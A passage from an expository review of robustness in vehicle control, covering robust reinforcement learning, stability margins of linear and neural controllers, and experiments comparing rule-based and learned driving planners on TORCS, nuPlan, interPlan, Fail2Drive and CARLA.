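Even the fast algorithms need a list of all situations. If four numbers describe a car's position, heading and speed, and each takes 100 values, there are 100 million situations. A second car raises that to 10¹⁶. Robustness adds little computation compared with the ordinary calculation, but that calculation is already infeasible for driving in traffic. Designers have to approximate, and the approximations usually lose the guarantee.

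### How much data robustness needs

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much data a robust policy needs compared with an ordinary one. They assume a simulator that can return any number of independent outcomes for each of S situations and A actions. The set U contains every environment whose probabilities lie within a distance σ of the simulator's, separately for each situation and action. Their algorithm estimates the simulator's probabilities by counting outcomes and then repeats the robust update. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the ordinary problem needs

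SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples to come within ε of the best possible score. The number for the robust problem depends on how the designer measures distance.

One measure is the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that the adversary may move from some outcomes to others. With this measure the robust problem needs

SA / ((1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, σ) ε²)

samples, which is never more than the ordinary number. For γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1 it is a tenth as many. Another measure is the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squares of the relative changes in probability. With σ = 1, the number of samples becomes SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²), or 100 times the ordinary number when γ = 0.99. Shi and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better in either of these cases.

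The saving under total variation arises because the adversary makes the values of different situations more similar. From any situation, it can send the car to the worst one with probability σ, so no situation is much better than the worst. With γ = 0.99, σ = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the best and worst values differ by at most about 10, compared with up to 100 in the ordinary problem. This smaller range makes errors in the estimated probabilities matter less.

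Rare events suggest why chi-squared sets can need more data. Changing an event's probability from p to q, and scaling the other outcomes to match, gives a chi-squared divergence of (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). If the simulated car crashes once in 10,000 tries and σ = 1, the adversary can raise the crash rate to about 1%. But a sample of 10,000 tries has a 37% chance of containing no crash. The estimated p is then zero, and the adversary can't raise the crash rate, because any increase from zero gives an infinite divergence. Under total variation with σ = 0.01, the adversary can raise the crash rate to about 1% whether or not the sample contains a crash.

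As σ grows under total variation, the designer needs fewer samples to find the best worst-case score, but that score falls, so needing less data doesn't mean better driving. The designer also can't tell from dry-road simulator samples how large σ has to be to include ice.

### Stability margins of simple controllers

For a controller with a few gains, an engineer can sometimes prove tolerance to change with a short calculation. Linear quadratic control assumes linear equations of motion and chooses the gains that minimise squared error plus squared control effort. In one dimension, let the error x obey dx/dt = ax + bu, and let the controller minimise ∫(qx² + ru²)dt, where q and r are positive weights. The best rule is u = −kx, and the equations for the optimum imply

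bk = 2a + q/p

where p is a positive number (px² is the cost still to come). So bk is greater than 2a. Now suppose that the steering acts m times as strongly as the model assumes. The error obeys dx/dt = (a − mbk)x and shrinks whenever mbk is greater than a, which is true for every m of one half or more. The loop therefore stays stable if the steering is half as strong as expected, or ten times as strong.

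Controllers with many variables have the same margin. They also tolerate a phase lag of 60 degrees, which is about half a second of delay at a crossover frequency of 2 radians per second.

These margins hold for continuous control. In the earlier example, where steering 2.5 times too strong made the car swing ever wider, the controller acted in separate steps, so its margin was smaller. Updating the command more often brings the margin closer to the continuous one. The assumption of linearity is a more serious limitation for a car on ice. Once the tyres reach the limit of their grip, m in effect falls towards zero and the guarantee no longer applies.

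The optimal rule also uses the exact state x, whereas a car has to estimate its position from noisy sensors. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, which combines each measurement with a prediction from the model. Linear quadratic control with such a filter is called LQG control. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) reports that LQG control has no guaranteed margins.

Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Let q be the weight on errors and s the strength of the disturbances. The control gains all equal f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter gains all equal d = 2 + √(4 + s). If the control acts m times as strongly as the filter assumes, stability requires

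m < 1 + 1/(df)

With q = s = 1, an actuator that is 6% too strong makes the loop unstable. With q = s = 10,000, an excess of 0.01% is enough. Doyle points out that engineers had often thought such settings made a controller less sensitive to model errors.

Many LQG controllers have good margins, but engineers have to check each one. The check takes little work for a controller this small, because a few inequalities capture the possible instabilities. Doyle also suggests designing the filter as if there were extra noise, which can restore some of the margin.

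### Proofs about neural controllers

*Rational Neural Network Controllers* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2023) explains why similar proofs take so much computation for neural networks. A standard proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls along every path the system can take. For a linear controller, engineers can find one by solving a matrix equation. For a neural controller, they also have to account for the activation function in every neuron, a nonlinear function that turns the neuron's input into its output.

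Many methods for proving stability replace each activation function with loose bounds. Tanh, a common activation function, gives an output of 0.995 for an input of 3, but the usual bounds allow any output between 0 and 3. A proof then has to cover every function within those bounds, including many that the network doesn't compute, so the search for a proof can fail even when the network is stable.

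The calculation also grows quickly with the size of the network. In the approach that Newton and Papachristodoulou build on, the proof contains variables for the neurons as well as for the physical system. In one of their examples, a network with five layers of five neurons balances a pendulum. The neurons and the pendulum's angle and speed give 27 variables. If the proof uses all terms up to the fourth degree, the solver has to find a matrix with 406 rows. For 1,000 neurons, the matrix would have about 500,000 rows and 250 billion entries. Solvers can exploit structure to shrink such problems, but the camera-based policy from KE:SAI is far larger than the pendulum network, with 68 million weights.

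Newton and Papachristodoulou propose building networks that are easier to analyse. They replace tanh with y = 4x/(x² + 4), which can be written exactly as y(x² + 4) − 4x = 0, so the proof needs no loose bounds. The replacement resembles tanh only for small inputs, since it falls back towards zero beyond x = 2. They also construct networks together with a stability proof, for small systems with noise and uncertain parameters. These methods require equations for the system being controlled. For a policy that drives from camera images, those equations would have to describe how every street looks from every position and in all weather.

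### The cost of caution on the icy bend

A guarantee over a wide set of environments can also make a car slower on ordinary days. If U contains both the dry and the icy version of the 50-metre bend, a worst-case policy takes it at the icy limit of 9.9 m/s every day of the year, while an adaptive policy can take it at up to 19.8 m/s whenever the road is dry. The bend takes 7.9 seconds at the lower speed and 4.0 at the higher one, so in a year with four icy days the worst-case policy loses about four seconds on each of the other 361. (A real car would keep below both limits.)

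The worst-case score doesn't count that loss. Suppose the adaptive policy detects ice with the half-second brake test from the earlier example. Its worst time is then 8.4 seconds, compared with 7.9 for the policy that always drives slowly, so the max-min criterion ranks the slow policy higher however rare ice is. A designer can instead score each policy by its regret, which is how much longer it takes than the best possible time on the same road. The slow policy's largest regret is about four seconds and the adaptive policy's is half a second, so the adaptive policy is better by this measure.

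Under rectangularity, the brake test is useless because the adversary can let the tyres grip during the test and then put ice on the bend. Iyengar proved that the best policy against such an adversary depends only on the present situation. The assumption that makes the robust problem solvable therefore also means that a policy gains nothing by adapting.

Adding slipperier roads to U slows the car further. If the designer includes a coefficient of friction of 0.05, the worst-case policy takes the bend at 5.0 m/s all year.

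### Guarantees from sampled environments

Designers can avoid choosing U if they have enough example environments. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, assume that environments come from an unknown probability distribution and that the designer has N independent draws from it. Before training, the designer chooses a distribution P₀ over policies. Training changes it to another distribution, P, from which the robot draws the policy it uses. If the cost of a run lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

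average cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

where KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training moved the distribution. A policy that fits the training environments closely by moving a long way from P₀ gets a weaker guarantee, so Majumdar and colleagues train by minimising the whole right-hand side. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and a KL term of 5, the square root is about 0.083. If training runs fail 5% of the time, the bound limits failures in new environments to about 13%.

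A wheeled robot trained to avoid obstacles in 1,000 simulated environments was guaranteed to cross at least 87.9% of new environments without a collision. A small drone had a guarantee of 88.6%, also based on 1,000 simulated environments, and succeeded in 18 of 20 physical trials. That result is consistent with the guarantee but only weakly supports it, because a drone with a true success rate of 75% would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

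The guarantee covers the average over environments, so a policy can satisfy it and still fail in every environment of some rare type. Road traffic would also need much lower failure rates. When a policy never fails in training, a sharper form of the bound limits the failure rate to about (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ))/N. With the same KL term and δ, guaranteeing at most one failure in a million drives would take about 19 million training environments without a failure.

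All these bounds hold only if new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones. A thousand independent drives in Boston in July might support a guarantee for further July drives there, but not for drives in Boston in January or in Singapore. Drives along the same few streets are not independent. Majumdar and colleagues also extend their method to test environments from a different distribution, but any such guarantee has to limit how different the new distribution can be, and no one can tell from Boston drives alone how much Singapore differs from Boston.

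## Experiments comparing simple controllers with neural networks

Nobody has a stability proof for a large neural network that drives in traffic, so researchers have to compare such networks with simple controllers by running both on the same task. Fair comparisons are hard because the two usually differ in more than their formulas. The simple controller may use fewer sensors or drive more slowly, and its designer may have written its rules with the test in mind.

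### Simulated robots

Simulated robots that hop, walk or swim are standard tests of reinforcement learning, and by 2017 most researchers trained multi-layer networks to control them. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) tested two simpler policies. In the linear policy, each motor command is a weighted sum of the sensor readings plus a constant. The radial-basis policy passes the readings through sine functions with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the weighted sum of the results.

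The radial-basis policy beat the published neural scores on five of the six tasks, and the linear policy came close to them on most. The linear policy scored 3,651 on the one-legged hopper, compared with 3,668 for the network, but 4,149 on a running robot, where the network scored 4,800. The linear policies also trained almost 20 times faster, because they have far fewer parameters. Most of that saving must come from computation, since they didn't consistently need fewer practice runs. The linear walker, for example, needed 36,840 runs to reach the score that the network reached in 14,250.

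A high score didn't make any of these policies robust. In the standard tasks, every run starts from nearly the same position. The walker walked well from an upright start, but a small push made it fall, and it couldn't get up. Rajeswaran and colleagues then started some training runs with the robot on the ground or facing the wrong way, and adjusted the rewards to match. Policies trained this way could recover from pushes, although their training included none. On the new walking task, a radial-basis policy with 500 sine functions did best and the network came second. The linear policy learned to stand up and move forward, but with a less efficient gait. A wider range of starts therefore helped simple policies as well as neural ones, but the linear formula worked less well when one policy had to learn two skills.

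### A cart-pole with altered physics

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, used a cart-pole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. They pushed it and also varied the pole length and cart mass. They trained three kinds of neural policy with a pole length of 0.5 and a cart mass of 1, in arbitrary units, and tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 2.0 and masses from 0.4 to 2.0. For comparison, they used a linear quadratic controller with gains calculated for the original pole and cart.

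The linear controller did well near the original values, but its performance fell quickly as the values moved away from them. The neural policies were more robust everywhere except with a short pole and a light cart, a combination that makes the system more sensitive to each command. Two of the three neural policies were trained against a second network designed to disturb them, which could explain their advantage, but the third, which had ordinary training, also did better than the linear controller.

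This result is consistent with the stability margins of linear quadratic control. Those margins cover control that acts more or less strongly than expected, but a longer pole also changes how the pole falls. An engineer who knew the new length could recalculate the gains almost at once, so the experiment tests fixed gains. A car with an unknown load is in the same situation unless something on board estimates the load.

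Zhang and Capel (2020), in *LEOC*, got the opposite ranking. Their hybrid policy blends a linear controller with a learned policy H(x):

u = r(x)(Wx + b) + (1 − r(x))H(x), with r(x) = 1/(1 + d(x))²

Here x is the state, W and b are the linear controller's gains and offset, and d(x) is a weighted squared distance from the point where the system should settle. The linear controller's share of control, r, is 1 at that point and a quarter where d = 1. Zhang and Capel changed masses and gravity to between half and five times their training values in three simulated tasks, including a cart-pole. The hybrid did as well as the linear controller, and both were more robust than two purely learned policies.

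However, all those tests started near the settling point, where the hybrid is designed to be almost identical to the linear controller. They show that adding a network need not make a good linear controller worse in that region. Han and colleagues used different learning algorithms and, apparently, conditions that took the pole further from where the linear model holds. The ranking of simple and neural controllers evidently depends on both the learning algorithm and the test conditions.

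### Short programs on race tracks

The best-documented dispute over simple and neural driving policies concerns TORCS, a car-racing simulator. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to train neural policies to drive from 29 sensor readings. They then searched for short programs that copied the networks, allowing only programs that switch between PID laws. One resulting program controls the accelerator with a PID law whose target engine speed is 0.44 on the sensor's scale when the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise.

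The programs took longer than the networks to lap the two training tracks, but they finished all four new tracks, while the networks crashed on every one. Verma and colleagues suggested that the programs' restricted form acts as a regulariser, which stops a policy from fitting the details of its training track too closely.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove slowly. A network that learns on a track with no sharp bends has no reason to learn to slow down for one. To test this, they retrained the networks with a different reward. At speed V, with the car at an angle θ to the track and a distance d from its centre, the reward per step is

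V × (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|)

The earlier work used β = 1, so for a car pointing straight along the track, going faster increases the reward whenever |d| is below 1. Rajabpour and colleagues set β to 0.5, so going faster increases the reward only when |d| is below 0.5 and reduces it when |d| is above 0.5. The car has to stay closer to the centre, which is easier at lower speed. The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds.

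| Track | Network, β = 1 | Program | Network, β = 0.5 | Finishers, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 0:54 | 1:02 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | crashed | 1:41 | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
| E-Road | crashed | 1:52 | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 1:50 | 2:39 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | crashed | 3:17 | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | crashed | 3:20 | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

The Aalborg networks are the best evidence against programs having an inherent advantage. They were faster than the program on their training track and on both new tracks, and they still finished. But there were only four of them, and if half of all such networks could finish a new track, all four would still finish about 6% of the time. Rajabpour and colleagues also reused the β = 1 results from the 2018 experiments instead of rerunning them, so other differences in training may have contributed.

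The slower networks were also unreliable to train. Only 13 of the 30 runs on G-Track-1 and 4 of the 15 on Aalborg produced a network that could complete a lap. For any given new track, about a third or fewer of all runs produced a network that could finish it. These failures mainly waste computing time, because a designer can see which networks fail on the training track and discard them.

A larger experiment partly supports both sides. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) used an improved way of finding programs and repeated training 25 times on each of five tracks. Pairing each training track with the other four gives 20 combinations. The programs crashed in more than half of the runs in 10 of the 20 combinations, and the networks did so in 18. In eight of those 18, most of the networks hadn't learned their own training track. Without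 those eight, the programs succeeded in 5 of 12 combinations and the networks in 2. The programs still did better than the networks, but fell well short of their perfect record in 2018.

In the same experiment, driving slowly may have helped one controller avoid crashes. The search for programs started from a hand-written PID controller that took 313 seconds to lap G-Track, compared with a median of 79 seconds for the networks. This controller didn't crash in any run on any of the five tracks.

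In another of the 2018 results, Verma and colleagues blocked the engine-speed and track-position readings half the time. The program drove 1,976 metres on the easier training track before crashing, while the network drove 21 metres. Driving slowly doesn't obviously explain this difference.

### Fewer inputs and a parking test

The number of inputs a policy receives can matter as much as its form. In a grid world, Rajabpour and colleagues trained a small network that could observe only the cells next to it and its own last action, much like the competing programs. After training on grids no larger than 12 by 12 cells, it kept a perfect score on 100 by 100 grids in four of five tasks. An earlier network that observed the whole grid scored almost nothing on the large grids. This fits the earlier argument about misleading cues, since a policy can't learn to rely on a cue it never receives.

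Driving a car out of a parking space was harder for both kinds of policy. The gap between the parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units long in training and 11 to 12 in the test. The neural networks' success rate fell from 86% to 18%, a generalisation gap of −79%. Programs with a few modes, such as "forward and left", fell from 26% to 16%, a gap of −38%. The networks therefore still did slightly better in the tighter spaces, although the programs had the smaller generalisation gap. However, two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did. A designer who could identify those two programs in advance would choose one of them over any of the networks.

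### Car-following rules in recorded traffic

The race tracks had no other traffic. nuPlan, a simulator built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving, puts the car among other road users for 15 seconds at a time. In non-reactive tests, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, while in reactive tests they respond to it. Each run gets a score from 0 to 100 that rewards progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and a safe time to collision. A collision that the car causes usually reduces the score to zero.

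Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared learned planners with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following rule from 2000. It sets the car's acceleration to

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front and a the maximum acceleration. The exponent δ is usually 4. The desired gap s* grows with speed, and in the original model it is

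s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab))

where s₀ is the gap at a standstill, T a time headway, Δv the speed at which the car is closing in, and b a comfortable rate of braking. Take a = 1 m/s², v₀ = 15 m/s, s₀ = 2 m and T = 1.5 s, and suppose that both vehicles travel at 10 m/s. The desired gap is then 17 metres. With an actual gap of 30 metres the car accelerates at about 0.5 m/s², and with a gap of 12 metres it brakes at about 1.2 m/s².

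IDM only sets the speed along a lane's centre line, and Dauner and colleagues found that any single target speed made it either too aggressive or too slow. Their planner, PDM-Closed, therefore runs IDM at five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit. It combines each speed with three paths, the centre line and one metre to either side of it, to make 15 proposals. It simulates four seconds of each proposal, predicting that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction. A hand-written formula scores the results for safety, progress and comfort, and the car follows the best proposal. If that proposal leads to a collision within the first two seconds of the simulation, the car makes an emergency stop.

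On Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan runs, PDM-Closed scored 92 in reactive traffic. Plain IDM scored 77 and the best learned planner 72. In non-reactive traffic, the scores were 93, 76 and 73. PDM-Closed's reactive score fell to 86 without the predictions, 88 with only one target speed, and 89 with only one sideways position. The improvement over IDM therefore comes from several parts of the design.

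### What the nuPlan score favours

The scoring formula in PDM-Closed closely resembles nuPlan's own, so at each moment the planner picks the proposal likely to score well on the benchmark. The learned planners in the comparison were mostly trained to copy human drivers. Even the human driver's exact path, when Dauner and colleagues replayed it in the simulator, scored only 80 in reactive traffic, compared with 94 in non-reactive traffic. The replayed path could not respond to the changed traffic as a person would have, so PDM-Closed's score of 92 is not evidence that it drives better than a person.

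Different objectives therefore explain some of the difference between the families. GIGAFLOW, a neural policy trained by self-play, supports this reading. It learned from a reward instead of human recordings, and *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 93.8 in reactive traffic. Like DriveZero and TerraZero, it was trained in very many simulated environments. However, optimising the score can have side effects. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the nuPlan scores of the planner Plan-R1 but also its peaks of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

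Reactive traffic may give PDM-Closed another advantage, because the other vehicles also follow IDM. When traffic becomes reactive, PDM-Closed's score drops only from 92.84 to 92.12, while the score of Diffusion Planner, a network that learned from human recordings, drops from 89.87 to 82.38. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) reports a similar drop for Intent2Drive, another learned system, from 93.02 to 84.05. Dauner and colleagues describe the reactive vehicles as unrealistically passive, so they may be a distribution shift for a network trained on human traffic.

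All planners on nuPlan receive an exact map and the exact position and speed of every object. On a real road, sensor errors might affect rules and networks differently. PDM-Closed extrapolates each object's measured velocity for several seconds, so an error of 1 m/s becomes an error of four metres by the end of its simulation, whereas a network could in principle learn to allow for noisy measurements. Because PDM-Closed receives exact inputs, its score also can't be compared with that of a network driving from camera images. The same caution applies to Fail2Drive, a test of driving networks in unfamiliar conditions that includes a rule-based planner.

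*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) addresses this problem by running textbook planners on the output of UniAD's learned perception system. That test is open-loop, so it can't show whether a perception error leads to a crash. In the closed-loop tests on nuPlan, the textbook planners still get exact object positions. The paper also tunes the planners' weights on 84 training scenarios to raise the official score, so these rules, too, are fitted to the metric.

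### Rare situations

Val14 is a weak test of changes in environment, because its runs come from the same collection of recordings as the training data and mostly show ordinary driving. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, built a harder test, interPlan, by adding obstacles, pedestrians or new destinations to nuPlan recordings. It has 80 scenarios, ten each of eight types, including road works, crashed cars and lane changes in heavy traffic. None of the planners was trained on these scenarios. The table gives scores in reactive traffic.

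| Planner | Kind | Val14 | interPlan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92 | 42 | −54% |
| IDM | rules | 77 | 31 | −60% |
| DTPP | learned | 73 | 25 | −66% |
| PDM-Open | learned | 54 | 25 | −54% |
| GameFormer | learned | 75 | 11 | −85% |

The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, again scored higher, but it earned some of its points by driving safely without completing the task. It can't change lanes, so it never reached the required lane in the 30 scenarios that called for a lane change. It still scored 62 there in each of the three traffic densities because it stayed on the road, hit nothing and drove smoothly. Those scenarios account for 55% of its total score. DTPP reached the required lane in a third of them and avoided collisions in 93%, and scored between 34 and 40.

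The extra components in PDM-Closed can also make it perform worse. With pedestrians stepping into the road, plain IDM scored 66 and PDM-Closed scored 48. PDM-Closed evaluates its speed options over a short horizon and sometimes responds to a pedestrian too late to stop. In one scenario it swerved around people at high speed when it could have waited. At the accident sites, DTPP scored 18 and every other planner scored 0.

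### The leading planners in 2026

By 2026, planners that combine a network with hand-written rules had the highest scores in published comparisons on both tests. The planner of Le Large and colleagues, also called Mosaic, scored 95.56 in non-reactive traffic and 94.18 in reactive traffic on Val14, and 54.10 on interPlan. Their comparison doesn't include RAD, a planner that adds dynamic replanning. *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that RAD significantly outperforms both PDM-Closed and recent hybrids, so the ranking of the top planners on interPlan is uncertain.

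Learned planners have improved a great deal since 2023, but PDM-Closed remains a strong competitor. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) presents a diffusion planner that averages 85.62 across six nuPlan settings, compared with 84.49 for PDM-Closed. Two of the six settings use Test14-hard, a set of difficult runs. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) points out that the set's makers chose runs on which PDM-Closed did badly, which biases the set against that planner. PDM-Closed averages about 70 there and about 92 in the other four settings. On interPlan, ExecDiffuser scored 38.35, a little below PDM-Closed's 42.

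Small differences on interPlan mean little, since one scenario is worth up to 1.25 points. Scores from different papers also may not be comparable. Diffusion Planner scored 24.71 on interPlan according to Le Large and colleagues, while *G2DP* (2026) reports a score of 52.90 for it on a set of interactive scenarios with similar categories.

### Networks and rules in one car

Even the purely learned planners on nuPlan only output a path and leave steering and acceleration to a parametric controller, a linear quadratic regulator. The nuPlan results therefore compare ways of choosing a path and don't test whether a network could replace the controller. Some neural policies, such as CaRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning, output steering and acceleration directly.

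Dauner and colleagues trained a small network to correct PDM-Closed's path so that it looked more like human driving. The tracking controller uses only the first two seconds of a path, so when the network corrected only the later part, the car drove exactly as it would have under PDM-Closed alone. The reactive score stayed at 92, while the open-loop score rose from 42 to 84. When the network corrected the whole path, the reactive score fell to 58.

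Other hybrids give the network substantial influence and use rules to check or refine its output. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* reproduces figures showing that adding rule-based refinement to Diffusion Planner raised its reactive score from 82.8 to 92.9 on Val14 and from 69.2 to 82.0 on Test14-hard. Because the learned planner is the same in both cases, this is stronger evidence that the rules help than a comparison between unrelated systems.

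Hallgarten and colleagues combined a language model with PDM-Closed. The language model chose a manoeuvre from a list once a second, such as merging left or overtaking an obstacle, and PDM-Closed planned the path ten times a second. With Llama-7B, this hybrid scored 53 on interPlan, while Llama-7B scored 16 when it had to output the path itself, even after extra training on nuPlan. In the lane-change scenarios, the hybrid reached the correct lane 43% of the time and avoided collisions 87% of the time, while PDM-Closed alone never reached the correct lane but avoided all collisions. The hybrid also sometimes switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting until it got stuck. It scored 48 with a larger version of Llama. With GPT-3.5 it scored 40, which was lower than PDM-Closed alone.

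Mosaic runs two complete planners, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive*, a neural planner with some rule-based processing of its own. It rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds and uses a scoring formula, again modelled on nuPlan's, to pick the better of those that remain. If neither planner's path passes the collision check, the car makes an emergency stop. Mosaic takes 2.0 seconds of computing per 15-second run, compared with 1.4 for PDM-Closed and 1.7 for FlowDrive* alone.

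Le Large and colleagues separated the effect of the check from the effect of having two planners. Each original planner caused 25 collisions in the 1,118 runs of Val14. With the new check and a harder emergency stop, PDM-Closed caused 17, FlowDrive* 15 and the combination 16. Without any check, the combination caused 40. The hand-written check therefore reduced collisions, and adding a second planner did not reduce them further. The second planner did improve the overall score, especially on interPlan, where the two planners alone scored about 43 and 44. At accident sites, each planner scored zero alone, and the combination scored 29.8.

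This check depends on the simulator's physics. Mosaic's emergency stop brakes at 8 m/s², about the most that a dry road allows. From 15 m/s, the car stops in 14 metres, well within the 30 metres it would otherwise cover during the check's two-second horizon. On ice, with a friction coefficient of 0.2, it would need 57 metres. This failure can't appear in nuPlan, because the simulator's car model has no tyre slip and the brakes work equally well on every road.

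## Tests of trained driving networks in new conditions and new cities

Most planners on nuPlan are trained and tested in the same four cities. To measure how a change in surroundings affects a trained network, researchers have to make the change themselves, and the results are easiest to interpret when they change one thing at a time.

### Building a controlled shift

An early standard test used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator released in 2017. A policy trained in one simulated town had to drive in another town, in different weather, or both. Mallak and Maalouf credit CARLA with popularising these tests. They also cite the 2019 paper *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, which found that policies that did well in their training conditions did much worse in new towns and bad weather. A new town changes the road layout, the buildings and the traffic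 all at once, so a low score doesn't show which change caused it. Later CARLA benchmarks often tested policies on the same types of scenario they had trained on, which is an even weaker test of generalisation.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) addresses both problems by testing each policy on pairs of routes. One route in each pair contains an ordinary CARLA situation, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. The other has the same streets, destination and starting positions for traffic, but with one change, such as a deer instead of the pedestrian. The 100 pairs cover 17 kinds of change, and the routes average 219 metres. The rules forbid training on the altered routes. Each policy drove with three random seeds.

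The paired routes in Fail2Drive differ in only one respect, so a difference in score shows the effect of that change. The pairing also cancels any difficulty that the two routes share. Orion, a policy that includes a language model, achieved a driving score of 77.8 on an older CARLA benchmark but only 53.0 on Fail2Drive's familiar routes. If the roads themselves cause part of that difference, that part doesn't affect the gap in score between paired routes.

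### Familiar and altered routes

The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | Main inputs | Familiar | Altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | −20% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | −24% |
| Orion | six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | −12% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | −20% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | −31% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and laser scanner | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22% |
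| PlanT 2.0 | exact object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | −32% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | exact simulator data | 97.0 | 95.3 | −2% |

The average gap for the seven learned policies was −22.8%, or about 15 percentage points. Of the seven, PlanT 2.0 had the best score on the familiar routes and the largest gap. Poor vision can't explain its losses, because it receives exact object positions from the simulator.

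The small gap for the rule-based policy, PDMLite-F2D, is weak evidence that rules generalise better, because the policy also gets exact data and Gerstenecker and colleagues built it by extending an existing program to handle their new scenarios. One of its purposes is to check that a new scenario can be solved. Its results do show that a car with good enough information could have driven nearly all of these routes.

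Gerstenecker and colleagues looked more closely at the four learned policies that did well on the familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. They combined the driving score and the success rate into a harmonic mean, which is zero if either is zero. This combined score fell by 53.6% on average when the altered route required behaviour that is rare in CARLA's training data, such as waiting at a blocked road. It fell by 33.6% when the car had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, but by only 7.2% when it had to slow down or stop for an unfamiliar object. The losses were smallest when the new object was irrelevant, such as a crowd standing on the pavement.

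On the blocked roads, a network could fail even when it had detected the obstacle or been given its position. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to continue at full speed. PlanT 2.0, which received the exact positions of the trucks and hay bales, lost 69.5% of its combined score in these scenarios. When a group of pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo hit them in 87% of cases. It usually slowed down, but its generated explanations of its driving often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

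The most extreme change was a wall across the road. All four policies fell from a combined score of around 100 to zero. Four of the five walls showed a full-size photograph of a road, and SimLingo steered along the road in the picture. The picture can't be the whole explanation, because the fifth wall showed bricks, TransFuser++ has a laser scanner that measures distance, and PlanT 2.0 doesn't use images.

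Other failures seem to involve misleading cues, as in the earlier example of a network that brakes because of a dashboard light. TransFuser++'s combined score fell from 33 to zero when the main warning sign was missing from a construction site. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero when the cones were missing, even though the large warning sign still blocked the lane. Each policy had apparently learned to change lanes in response to one feature of CARLA's construction sites, and it drove into the remaining objects when that feature was missing.

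Some of the smaller losses are less serious than they look. When stop signs had snow or stickers on them, SimLingo's rate of stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33%, but it still recognised the signs and stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises. The results for each kind of change rest on few routes, because the 100 pairs were split among 17 kinds, or about six pairs each.

### Night, snow and city streets

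Fail2Drive mostly changes objects and keeps the light and the season the same. Mallak and Maalouf instead changed conditions such as the season and the time of day, up to three at a time, and counted how often a policy completed its short run.

The basic networks were all trained on the same recordings from rural roads on dry summer days. Across the changed conditions, a fully connected network, in which every neuron receives every input, succeeded in an average of 36.9% of runs. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, averaged 40.4%. A vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns which patches to combine, averaged 57.2%.

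Pretrained visual features improved success much more. A large network already trained on general image collections turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its weights stay fixed, and only a small transformer learns to steer from those numbers. Success rose to 84.0% with features from DINO, 86.4% with CLIP and 88.5% with BLIP-2. After three simultaneous changes, the BLIP-2 policy still succeeded in 89.8% of runs, compared with 49.4% for the transformer without pretrained features. The large networks had presumably learned from many pictures of cities, snow and darkness, so the changed conditions were new only to the small steering network.

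The features also take time to compute. The table shows how far a car travels during one decision at 15 metres per second.

| Policy | Success in changed conditions | Time per decision | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.4% | about 7 ms | 0.1 m |
| Vision transformer | 57.2% | 16.8 ms | 0.25 m |
| With DINO features | 84.0% | about 40 ms | 0.6 m |
| With CLIP features | 86.4% | about 67 ms | 1 m |
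| With BLIP-2 features | 88.5% | 2,355 ms | 35 m |

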